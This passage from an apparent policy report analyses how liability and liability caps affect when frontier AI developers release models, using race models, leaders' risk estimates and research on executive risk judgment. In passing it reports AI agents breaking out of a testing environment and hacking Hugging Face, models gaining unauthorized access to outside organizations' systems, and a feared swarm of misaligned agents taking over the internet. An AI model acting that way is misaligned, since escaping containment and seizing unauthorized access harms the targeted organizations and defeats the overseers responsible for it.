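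Liability could make restraint stable when the shared cost of a disaster is too small to do so alone. Suppose that the shared cost is 100, and that a player who accelerates and comes first also expects to pay 150 in damages. A player who accelerates against a cautious rival comes first three times in four, which adds 112.5 in expected liability. The total of 212.5 exceeds the gain of 200, so each player is better off holding back if the other does. If a cap reduces the expected damages from 150 to 50, the total falls to 137.5 and each player is better off accelerating. The original model doesn't include liability, but this extension shows that a cap could both speed up one company and remove its reason to expect its rivals to wait.

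Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race starts, while in Tan's model the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. But rivals can still respond to one another during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep developing a technology until they decide to stop, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the next step would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carried a 3% chance of disaster, the firm would want to stop provided its rival did too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the first to stop can count on the second to follow.

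This depends on the firms seeing and trusting each other. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes becomes a possible outcome. If each firm also thinks it likely that its rival would never stop, racing until disaster becomes the only possible outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research catches up. They pace themselves when the risk is high and race when it is low. Keeping new capabilities secret until release makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

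These results provide little reassurance about disasters that companies think very unlikely, because companies race when they perceive the risk as low. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Liability would make them do so, but in these models a disaster leaves no profits to pay damages. Firms would have to pay after smaller accidents or through deposits made in advance.

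*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a simpler case for restraint. It argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and that a 1% chance is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for the United States and China to cooperate. All these arguments hold only if decision-makers believe in the danger and expect the other side to believe in it too.

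### Sharing the prize and choosing how much safety to buy

"Winner takes all" describes the 2026 market poorly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to frontier models. Tan is considering a later stage, when the first AGI might give its owner a decisive lead. If the follower instead kept 40% of the prize, the threshold in the original example would be $55.6 billion with no liability, $66.7 billion with $20 billion of liability and $333.3 billion with $500 billion. Capped liability would then delay release as much as uncapped liability does when the winner takes everything. If the follower kept 50%, neither company would gain by releasing first.

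Tan therefore recommends combining liability with a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its profits. Without liability, the winner would have to give the follower about 48% of the prize to raise the release threshold to the planner's.

The number of competitors also matters. Tan expects the shared loss to cancel with any number of players, but with five, the liability needed to match the planner's choice rises from 2D to 5D. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors then slow down too. Uncapped liability might serve as such a commitment if rivals believed the firm feared it.

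Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how carefully teams build an AI system, not when they release it. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Capability varies randomly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to reducing safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, and at e = 1 the team considers that success as bad as a disaster.

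If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, between two teams eliminates the risk. If two teams with e = 1 know both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that information usually helps, but they study the effect of learning that a rival has stopped, not of learning how capable it is.

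Armstrong and colleagues left liability out of their model, but it can be added. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must pay a penalty worth half the difference between success and disaster. Solving the two-team example again with this penalty gives a safety level of 0.83, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If a cap reduces the penalty to a tenth of that difference, the chance of disaster is 41%. In this example, competition weakens the effect of liability but does not cancel it. The cap makes the winner's system more dangerous even though the model does not include release dates.

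### Companies that think they are safer

So far both players' systems have been equally safe. Tan also considers a company that believes its system is safer than its rival's, and finds this belief in several AI leaders' explanations for racing. Such a company has an extra incentive to release first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium equals D times the difference in safety, so a worse disaster now encourages an earlier release.

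With a shared loss of $1 trillion, a very small difference in safety can offset the whole cost of release. If the company puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 89%, the premium is $10 billion, which covers that cost, so without liability the company would release for any prize. With liability of $500 billion, it would release only if the prize were at least $55.6 billion. But if it thought its rival was five percentage points less safe than itself, the premium would offset the expected cost of that liability and return the threshold to $11.1 billion. If liability were capped at $20 billion, a difference of 1.2 points would eliminate the threshold.

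The premium reverses for a company that thinks it is less safe than its rival. With no liability, a company that put its rival's chance of success at 95% and its own at 90% would wait until the prize was worth $66.7 billion. But both companies can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right, and a damages award would have to be large enough to outweigh that belief before it slowed either of them.

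### The fear of falling behind

Trout thinks that for many start-ups that depend on investors, the prospect of falling behind competitors is more salient than liability for extreme events. If such a company misses its growth targets, its backers may leave, and it may have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder for growth. This danger is constant, whereas a catastrophic judgment is rare and uncertain.

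Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem can win business. They have much less reason to reward a company for preventing a disaster that has never happened. To show that companies neglect safety, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that companies do too little, but not that liability has no influence on them. Trout, whose argument supports compulsory insurance, works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

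Trout's hunch is that holding $20 billion or $80 billion in cash would hardly change what Sam Altman and Elon Musk do. In Tan's model, if the company could pay nothing without this cash and the chance of disaster is 10%, holding $20 billion raises the release threshold from $11.1 billion to $13.3 billion, and holding $80 billion raises it to $20 billion. Neither sum would affect a company that expected a prize of $50 billion, so the hunch is reasonable even if both men calculate carefully. It doesn't follow that they would ignore a judgment of $500 billion.

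The argument from survival has also weakened since Trout made it in 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $60 billion. Anthropic now has enough money to survive losing a few weeks' sales, though it may still fear losing customers permanently.

An experiment gives some support to Trout's view of motives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where a safe choice moved them forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the participant's own risk of a setback, which applied only if that participant won or tied. As with liability in Tan's model, the rival did not share the loss.

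Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Their rivals' behavior mattered more. Among 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 in the fullest models. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead. These patterns come from analyses done only after the planned tests had found nothing, so they need confirmation. The lowest maximum risk was 10%, so the experiment can't show how people treat a danger of 1 in 1,000.

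### Rivals beyond the reach of US courts

A US judgment may not worry a foreign developer that keeps its assets abroad, especially if courts in its home country would refuse to enforce the judgment. A foreign company that earns a lot in the United States has more to lose. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country may be better able than another to push the risks of AGI onto others, and that this would change its choices.

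Suppose a US company faces liability of $500 billion and an equally safe foreign rival faces none. Under Tan's formula, applied to each company separately, the foreign company is willing to release first once the prize reaches $11.1 billion, while the US company waits until it reaches $66.7 billion. Liability would then change who releases first without making anyone safer, and the outcome would be worse if the foreign system were more dangerous. This is the strongest competitive argument for a liability cap, although a cap of $20 billion would still leave the US company's threshold at $13.3 billion, slightly above its rival's.

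However, the foreign company may have no reason to hurry. If it would also lose $1 trillion in a disaster, and knows that liability will delay the US company's release, it does better to wait too. Its expected loss is $65 billion if it releases when the prize is $50 billion, but only about $50 billion if it releases just before the prize reaches $66.7 billion. A cap on the US company's liability would remove that delay and lead the foreign company to release earlier as well. But if the foreign company doesn't believe there is a risk of disaster, it will release as soon as it expects a profit, regardless of US law.

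The effect of competition also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be far from ready, the leader could ignore the race and decide as if it were alone. US liability could then delay the leader's release without causing it to lose the race. The leader would lose that freedom as the rival caught up, and Tan warns that a lagging company that saw the leader close to release might rush out an unsafe system.

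## Why do leaders who see a high risk of catastrophe go on building?

Some of the people who run frontier developers put the danger far above 1 in 1,000. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave AI a 25% chance of going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. Both have kept building. This may suggest that the possibility of a court judgment wouldn't stop them either, though that depends on what their estimates mean and why they carry on.

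### What the percentages measure

Amodei was answering a question about his "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He said he hated the term and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his figure as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but doesn't name an interview as the source. Amodei's words at the summit cover more than extinction. The question as Axios posted it online is also broader, referring to the probability that AI "ends in disaster" (reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*).

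His 2026 warnings are just as broad. In January he wrote of a "real danger" of civilization-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also warned of authoritarian states using AI for total surveillance (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*), which would be a very bad outcome even if everyone survived.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, report other estimates, which cover different outcomes and periods:

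| Who | When | Figure | Outcome | Period reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 or earlier | Up to 20% | "Doom", undefined | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 2026 or earlier | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
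| Machine learning researchers, typical survey answer | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | None |

When the 2022 survey asked only about extinction through people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI as a whole. Estimates like these can evidently double depending on how the question is worded or who answers it.

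Some leaders have described the danger without giving a percentage. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, DeepMind's parent company, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Others say the danger depends on what people do. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without better ways to align it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". On that view, a figure of 25% depends partly on a forecast of how well people will behave.

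These figures also describe AI development as a whole, whereas a release decision concerns one model. Suppose Amodei's 25% is spread evenly over 50 major releases by all companies (the 50 is invented). Each release then carries a risk of about 0.57%. If extra testing halved the risk of one release, it would remove 0.29 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.34 points that justified waiting in the earlier example without a cap. A chief executive can therefore think the industry is on a very dangerous path and still see the next launch as a small risk.

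### The rival who would build it anyway

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 in posts on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as careful. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

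China seems to be the rival that worries Amodei most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI may hand it to authoritarian powers. According to SmarterX, he said at Davos in January 2026 that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be "between me and Demis" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). He was confident that the two of them could work it out.

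This is a reason to stay ahead of China, but not necessarily to go as fast as possible. Amodei accepts that US companies could slow down by as much as their lead. With a nine-month lead, for example, they could spend up to nine months on safety and still finish first.

The fear of rivals may also be exaggerated. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so a leading company also creates some of this competition itself.

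### Being the safer company

Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose differently from Coxon. He calls it a "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that careful practices are possible so that other companies copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

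There is some evidence for this mechanism. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. A reporter who interviewed Coxon said on TPT that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. But he left after four months, and according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was genuine but inadequate given the pressure it was under.

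Anthropic also may not be much safer than its rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Amodei considers Anthropic's incidents less severe, but Tan's saviour premium would tempt any company that believes it is safer, whether or not it is.

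The argument also doesn't require Anthropic to go as fast as it does. Amodei says a company can set an example without being in front, though the example is then less powerful.

### The benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived an early-stage cancer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But suppose that Amodei is right about the benefits and that the chance of a good outcome is 75%.

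Slowing down could still be the better choice. Suppose a good outcome brings 100 years of benefits, a bad one brings none, and slowing down takes away one of those years. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.76 percentage points. For someone who cares only about the next 30 years, it has to raise the chance by about 2.6 points. Someone with two years to live would never accept the delay, because no improvement in the odds could make up for losing half the remaining time.

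Amodei writes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, which suggests a reduction of far more than 2.6 points. His premises therefore favor slowing down, as he now says.

Developers have also argued that they need powerful models to learn how to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, and compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he calls current models a "gold mine" for this research, so the same argument now supports taking time to study them.

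### Waiting for everyone else

At Davos, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei agreed. Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, but both men said they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over the next nine hours, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He accepts that safety measures have significant costs but says that pacing is "well worth" them (ABC News, *Divisions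 emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

None of this meant stopping. Amodei's proposal allowed training to continue, and in November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

The models in the previous section show why a company might want to slow down only if its rivals do. The need for coordination is therefore the most convincing explanation so far, but it doesn't excuse everything the companies have done. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Anthropic took only one step in Amodei's September plan alone, which was to admit evaluators, and that need not delay anything. On August 28, about two weeks before Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best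 public one.

Leaders could make the same statements out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. A company that slows down alone gives up its position, but a slowdown that binds every company tends to protect the leader. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead many times.

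### Are the warnings marketing?

Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% in a post supporting Coxon, weeks before Anthropic's share offering. Axios reported that many people saw it as a blunder or as deliberate "fear marketing". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that skeptics suspect companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful.

Coxon doesn't fit this explanation well. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too. He also said that executives tone down their fears in public "to sound sensible". If the fears were marketing, executives would probably exaggerate them. This is one former employee's account, but Marks likewise says that more senior employees are more worried.

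The warnings also predate the products. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Altman and Amodei worried publicly about runaway AI in the 2010s. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. Sincere warnings can still help sell a product, so marketing may influence when leaders speak and how dramatically, but it probably isn't the source of their beliefs.

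### Living with the number

A person can believe a danger is real and seldom act on that belief. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes.

Axios explains that people inside AI companies can also use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses the number that way may never calculate anything with it. Expected liability should be calculated from the probability that the developer actually uses when it decides whether to launch, and a figure given on a conference stage may not be that probability.

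The leaders have acted on their beliefs to some extent, though. After break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its successors as his two reasons for wanting slower progress. He had put the risk at 25% a year earlier, so the incident seems to have influenced him more than his own estimate did.

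### What damages add to the fear of death

Ordinary damages give a developer no extra reason to avoid causing human extinction, since nobody could sue afterwards. If the risk of their own deaths doesn't stop the developer's leaders from building, the threat of a lawsuit probably wouldn't either.

In the AXRP interview, Weil argues that leaders go on building because they value their own lives at far less than the world would lose in a catastrophe. He imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. This exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world. But a founder who valued his own life at $100 billion would count the risk of dying as an expected loss of only $100,000.

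At a 20% risk, the same founder's expected loss would be $20 billion. Filan made a similar objection to Weil, arguing that developers already have strong reasons to avoid the danger if it is above 10%. He suggested that the problem may be their judgment more than their incentives. Weil called this "a fair critique".

The argument from personal stake, however, doesn't cover a leader who thinks a rival would cause the same disaster if he held back. He doesn't expect holding back to save his life, so the risk of his own death doesn't affect his decision, just as the shared loss didn't in Tan's model. Damages that only his company would pay can still affect it, so liability can deter him even if death doesn't, provided that someone is still able to collect after the disaster.

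In September 2026, Amodei described his fear of such a disaster, in which a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that Anthropic had a 1% chance of causing $300 billion in damage this way, and would then have a 50% chance of having to pay for it. If victims could collect only the company's $146.6 billion in liquid funds, its expected liability would be $733 million. Avoiding that liability would almost justify an $850 million delay that removed the whole risk. With a $20 billion cap, expected liability would be only $100 million. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, such a swarm might escape during testing, so this liability could affect how a company trains and tests its models as well as when it releases them.

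### Leaders who doubt the danger

Mark Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown. On September 15, 2026, he said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act individually on safety (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). He explained that people won't want AI agents that fail to do what they ask (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). Customers' preferences do little for strangers, such as the victims of the blackout in the first section, so his argument relies on liability to protect them. A low cap on liability would remove part of the incentive he describes. But he was arguing against a slowdown, and his remark doesn't show that fear of damages has ever delayed a Meta model.

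A leader who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will also expect to pay very little for it. If Zuckerberg put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 100,000 and the chance of having to pay for it at 50%, his expected liability would be only $2.5 million. Weil agreed on AXRP that liability alone would not much worry Meta if its leaders were as doubtful about extinction as Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist.

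Weil's answer is the compulsory insurance described earlier, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. If an insurer saw a 1% chance of paying out $20 billion, it would charge at least $200 million, and the developer would have to pay that whatever its chief executive believed. Filan replied that insurers might not know what to look for either. Weil answered that regulators would need to know even more, but he conceded that no policy short of a ban would prevent a disaster from a system that looked safe on all the available evidence.

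## Do executives give weight to very unlikely losses?

Expected liability is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, but psychologists have found that people seldom weigh unlikely losses this way. One executive might ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion judgment, while another might worry about it as if the chance were 1 in 20. A liability cap would affect the second executive much more than the first.

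### Rounding down and overreacting

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 theory of risky choice allows for both reactions. People can give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, but their response to very small ones is less predictable. As Trout summarizes the theory, people either round these down to zero or greatly overweight them. They may be sorting chances into rough categories, such as "it certainly won't happen" and "it may happen". A danger that moves from the first category to the second can then seem important, even if it is no more likely than before.

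*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments, one on insurance and one on warranties, in which many participants bid nothing for protection against an unlikely loss. Someone who multiplied the probability by the loss would have bid at least a small amount. These participants seem to have ignored any risk whose probability fell below some threshold.

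How a risk is presented can move it across that threshold. According to the same review, managers take earthquake risk far more seriously when told that a plant has a 1 in 5 chance of at least one earthquake during its 25-year life than when told that the chance is 1 in 100 each year. The two figures describe almost the same risk, so a manager who calculated expected losses would react similarly to both. AI developers could also describe their risks either way. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per release sounds negligible, but 50 such releases carry a nearly 5% chance of at least one disaster.

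Probability neglect can mean ignoring very unlikely losses, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with people who focus on a frightening outcome and forget how unlikely it is. His paper *Probability neglect* begins with Americans who gave up flying and bought gas masks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People this frightened might pay as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk as a 1 in 1,000 risk. A developer that ignored unlikely losses would launch too early for its own financial good, while a frightened one would wait too long.

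Hope can have a similar effect. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Business of Managing Decisions*, the researcher Rottenstreich warns that executives who are emotionally attached to a product launch may treat every probability alike. They may forget the odds and think instead about how hard the team has worked or how thrilling it would be to read about the product's success.

### How managers judge risk

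Trout writes that behavioral economists widely accept that individuals buy too little insurance against rare catastrophes, but that most studies look at consumers or don't separate them from firms. Consumers' reasons for buying insurance may not apply to companies. For example, people who bought flood or earthquake insurance in the 1970s said their most important reason was that someone else had bought it. Kunreuther and colleagues, however, believe that most lessons about individuals also apply to firms. Their main example is the chemical industry, where companies thought an accident like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, was too unlikely to deserve attention.

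*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed studies of executives and found that they paid little attention to probability estimates. Performance targets strongly affected their decisions, and they distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. Shapira also surveyed 700 managers for the Russell Sage Foundation's *Risk Taking* and found that executives imagined possible scenarios instead of estimating probabilities.

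Managers who ignore probabilities may still take catastrophes seriously. *Missing the boat or sinking the boat* (Mullins and Forlani, 2005) describes this research as finding that managers judge a risk by how much they could lose. They could therefore see a $500 billion judgment as a serious risk even if it was very unlikely, provided they considered that scenario.

Executives' willingness to take risks also depends on whether the company could survive the loss. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When returns were below target but no loss could be ruinous, 71% preferred to take risks. When 75 of the managers then considered choices that included ruinous losses, 64% of them switched to avoiding risk.

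A cap could matter a lot to managers like these. For a company as rich as Anthropic, a $20 billion cap would make an otherwise ruinous loss survivable, and a company that had fallen behind its rivals might then take the risk. But the managers in the study were making choices in an experiment, and the results don't show how likely ruin has to be before real executives react to it.

Managers may also underrate a danger because they expect to control it. *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Riabacke, 2006) cites an earlier study in which 73% of managers considered risk manageable. Riabacke then interviewed 12 managers at two Swedish forestry companies, and all of them agreed, though only one said that he tried to quantify risks. They ranked collecting more information first among responses to a risky problem, and ranked delaying the decision well below working to reduce the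 risk. Four of the 12 said they would avoid a risk that could be catastrophic for the company.

Twelve managers are too few to generalize from, but Amodei makes a similar distinction when he denies that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He may be right, because safety work can change the odds. But an executive who thinks this way can easily assume that a danger will be under control by launch.

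### Large companies and rare disasters

*Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Useem, 2018) draws on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than 100 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The insurer Travelers helped fund the work. Kunreuther and Useem found that some decision-makers considered a disaster so unlikely that it fell below their "threshold level of concern", and that many firms resisted paying upfront for protection.

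Kunreuther told Knowledge at Wharton that firms had put very little emphasis on improbable events before September 11, 2001. Useem said interviewees consistently named four wake-up calls: the 2001 attacks, major hurricanes, the 2008–09 financial crisis, and the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. Directors typically said their boards had not discussed catastrophic risk 15 years earlier but now did. Even companies that had escaped these events reacted to them, so an AI developer might learn from a rival's disaster.

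This evidence is about real firms, but it is largely what leaders said about themselves, and they have reasons to sound prudent. A board can also discuss a danger without giving up any revenue to avoid it.

Volkswagen may be an example of a large, old company that ignored a legal risk. It installed software that cheated emissions tests, and Kunreuther believes the company put the chance of detection below its threshold of concern. He and Useem relied on public information and interviewed nobody at Volkswagen. The company might instead have weighed the risk and decided the profits were worth it.

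Executives have to fear other financial losses besides damages. According to Wharton's *Issue Brief*, Kunreuther and Useem also studied S&P 500 companies whose shares fell by at least 20% relative to their industry over ten trading days at some point between 2000 and 2011. When a disaster caused the fall, the shares took 58 weeks on average to recover. A liability cap would not stop customers and investors from leaving, so a company with capped liability would still have some financial reason to avoid a disaster.

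### Can a developer's specialists correct these errors?

A frontier developer can draw on more than its chief executive's intuition. Its lawyers can estimate its exposure to liability, auditors and insurers can ask difficult questions, and directors can insist on seeing a worst-case scenario. Insurers sometimes judge rare dangers better than other experts do. Trout reports that in 1981, premiums for US nuclear plants implied a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned study had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years, and later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure.

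However, specialists also have thresholds. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the next year with 99.5% confidence, so an insurer can meet the standard without preparing for losses it expects less than once in 200 years.

A company can also miscalculate its total risk. Bromiley and Rau (2016), in *A Better Way of Managing Major Risks*, point out that the total risk of a portfolio depends on how closely the individual risks are related. An AI disaster could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations at once, and a risk department that assessed each separately might underestimate their combined harm to the company.

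The specialists also have to persuade the people in charge. Half of Riabacke's interviewees said most important decisions were made higher up. If the same is true of a frontier developer, the psychology of a few leaders could still determine when it releases a model.

Trout argued in 2025 that these leaders are especially likely to neglect rare risks. The industry was young then and had not had a major accident. Many developers were start-ups, whose founders tend to be optimistic and overconfident and whose investors reward rapid growth. Trout thinks older firms in industries that have had catastrophes tend to manage rare risks better. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in this argument but did not fund the research. The argument fits less well for Google and Meta, which are established companies, and for Anthropic, which has had public stockholders since November 2026.

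Mullins and Forlani's own experiment partly contradicts this view of founders. They asked leaders of some of America's fastest-growing firms to choose among four hypothetical ventures, and 83% picked one of the two with the lowest chance of a loss. Most preferred the risk of missing an opportunity to the risk of a failed launch. But these leaders could see the chance of failure. Founders could be cautious about a risk they can see and still overlook a remote one. Mullins and Forlani cite other research in which an illusion of control made new ventures seem less risky.

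Optimists may estimate the average danger correctly but believe that their own is lower. A chief executive could accept that a typical frontier model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still assume 0.1% for the company's own model, which would cut the executive's estimate of expected liability by 90%. Trout cites research suggesting that worried people, by contrast, are more likely to notice very small risks, so leaders who publicly give high odds of an AI catastrophe may be more alert to remote liability than most executives.

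### After a near miss or a first verdict

People don't always become more careful after a near miss. Kunreuther and Useem warn that business leaders tend to congratulate themselves on escaping a disaster instead of asking why they were lucky. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation in which participants took precautions that worked so well that they concluded earthquakes did little damage and then invested too little in protection. A developer whose safeguards have stopped every attack could make the same mistake.

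Morgan Stanley, an investment bank with offices in the World Trade Center, did learn from a near miss. After a bomb exploded in the center's basement in 1993, the bank's head of security insisted on yearly evacuation drills. On September 11, 2001, he got nearly all of its roughly 4,000 people out, but died after going back in to check for anyone left behind.

Insurers reacted much more slowly to the threat of terrorism. Before 2001, US insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge, and earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars had changed little. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout reports that they then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and that the premium per dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Part of this increase was reasonable, because insurers had lost capital and learned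 that attacks could be far worse than they had assumed. But although insurers specialize in pricing risk, they had usually charged nothing for terrorism until it caused them a huge loss.

A first large verdict against an AI company could have a similar effect on other developers. What it would do to the effect of a cap depends on how much weight they gave the risk afterwards. Take the earlier worked example, with an $850 million cost of waiting and a 50% chance of having to pay for a $500 billion disaster, and suppose that waiting would remove a 0.5% chance of that disaster:

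| How the developer treats the 0.5% chance | Liability avoided, no cap | Liability avoided, $20 billion cap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As zero | $0 | $0 | Launches either way |
| As 0.5% | $1.25 billion | $50 million | Waits only without the cap |
| As 3% | $7.5 billion | $300 million | Waits only without the cap |
| As 10% | $25 billion | $1 billion | Waits either way |

The cap changes the decision only if the developer gives the danger a weight between the earlier thresholds of 0.34% and 8.5%. A verdict could lead a developer that had ignored the danger to give it a weight in that range, or a weight above 8.5%, at which it would wait even with a cap.

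If legislators enact a liability cap before any disaster, developers who ignore the risk won't change their plans, so the law may look harmless. But the cap would still be in force when a disaster made them pay attention, and could then remove their financial reason to wait. It would also limit the first verdict. A $20 billion award would not threaten the survival of the richest developers, so it might change their thinking less than a $500 billion award would.

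A cap enacted after a huge verdict could speed up releases immediately, because developers would by then be giving the risk some weight. This could be useful if they had overreacted, for example by delaying valuable models because they treated a 1 in 100,000 danger as 1 in 100. But a developer that overestimates its liability may still take too little care, since expected liability leaves out harm that no court could compensate. The fear may also fade without a cap. Kunreuther and colleagues note that people build houses on flood plains again as memories of the last flood recede. A permanent cap would remain in force after the fear had faded.

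## Do short tenures and pay horizons weaken long-tail liability?

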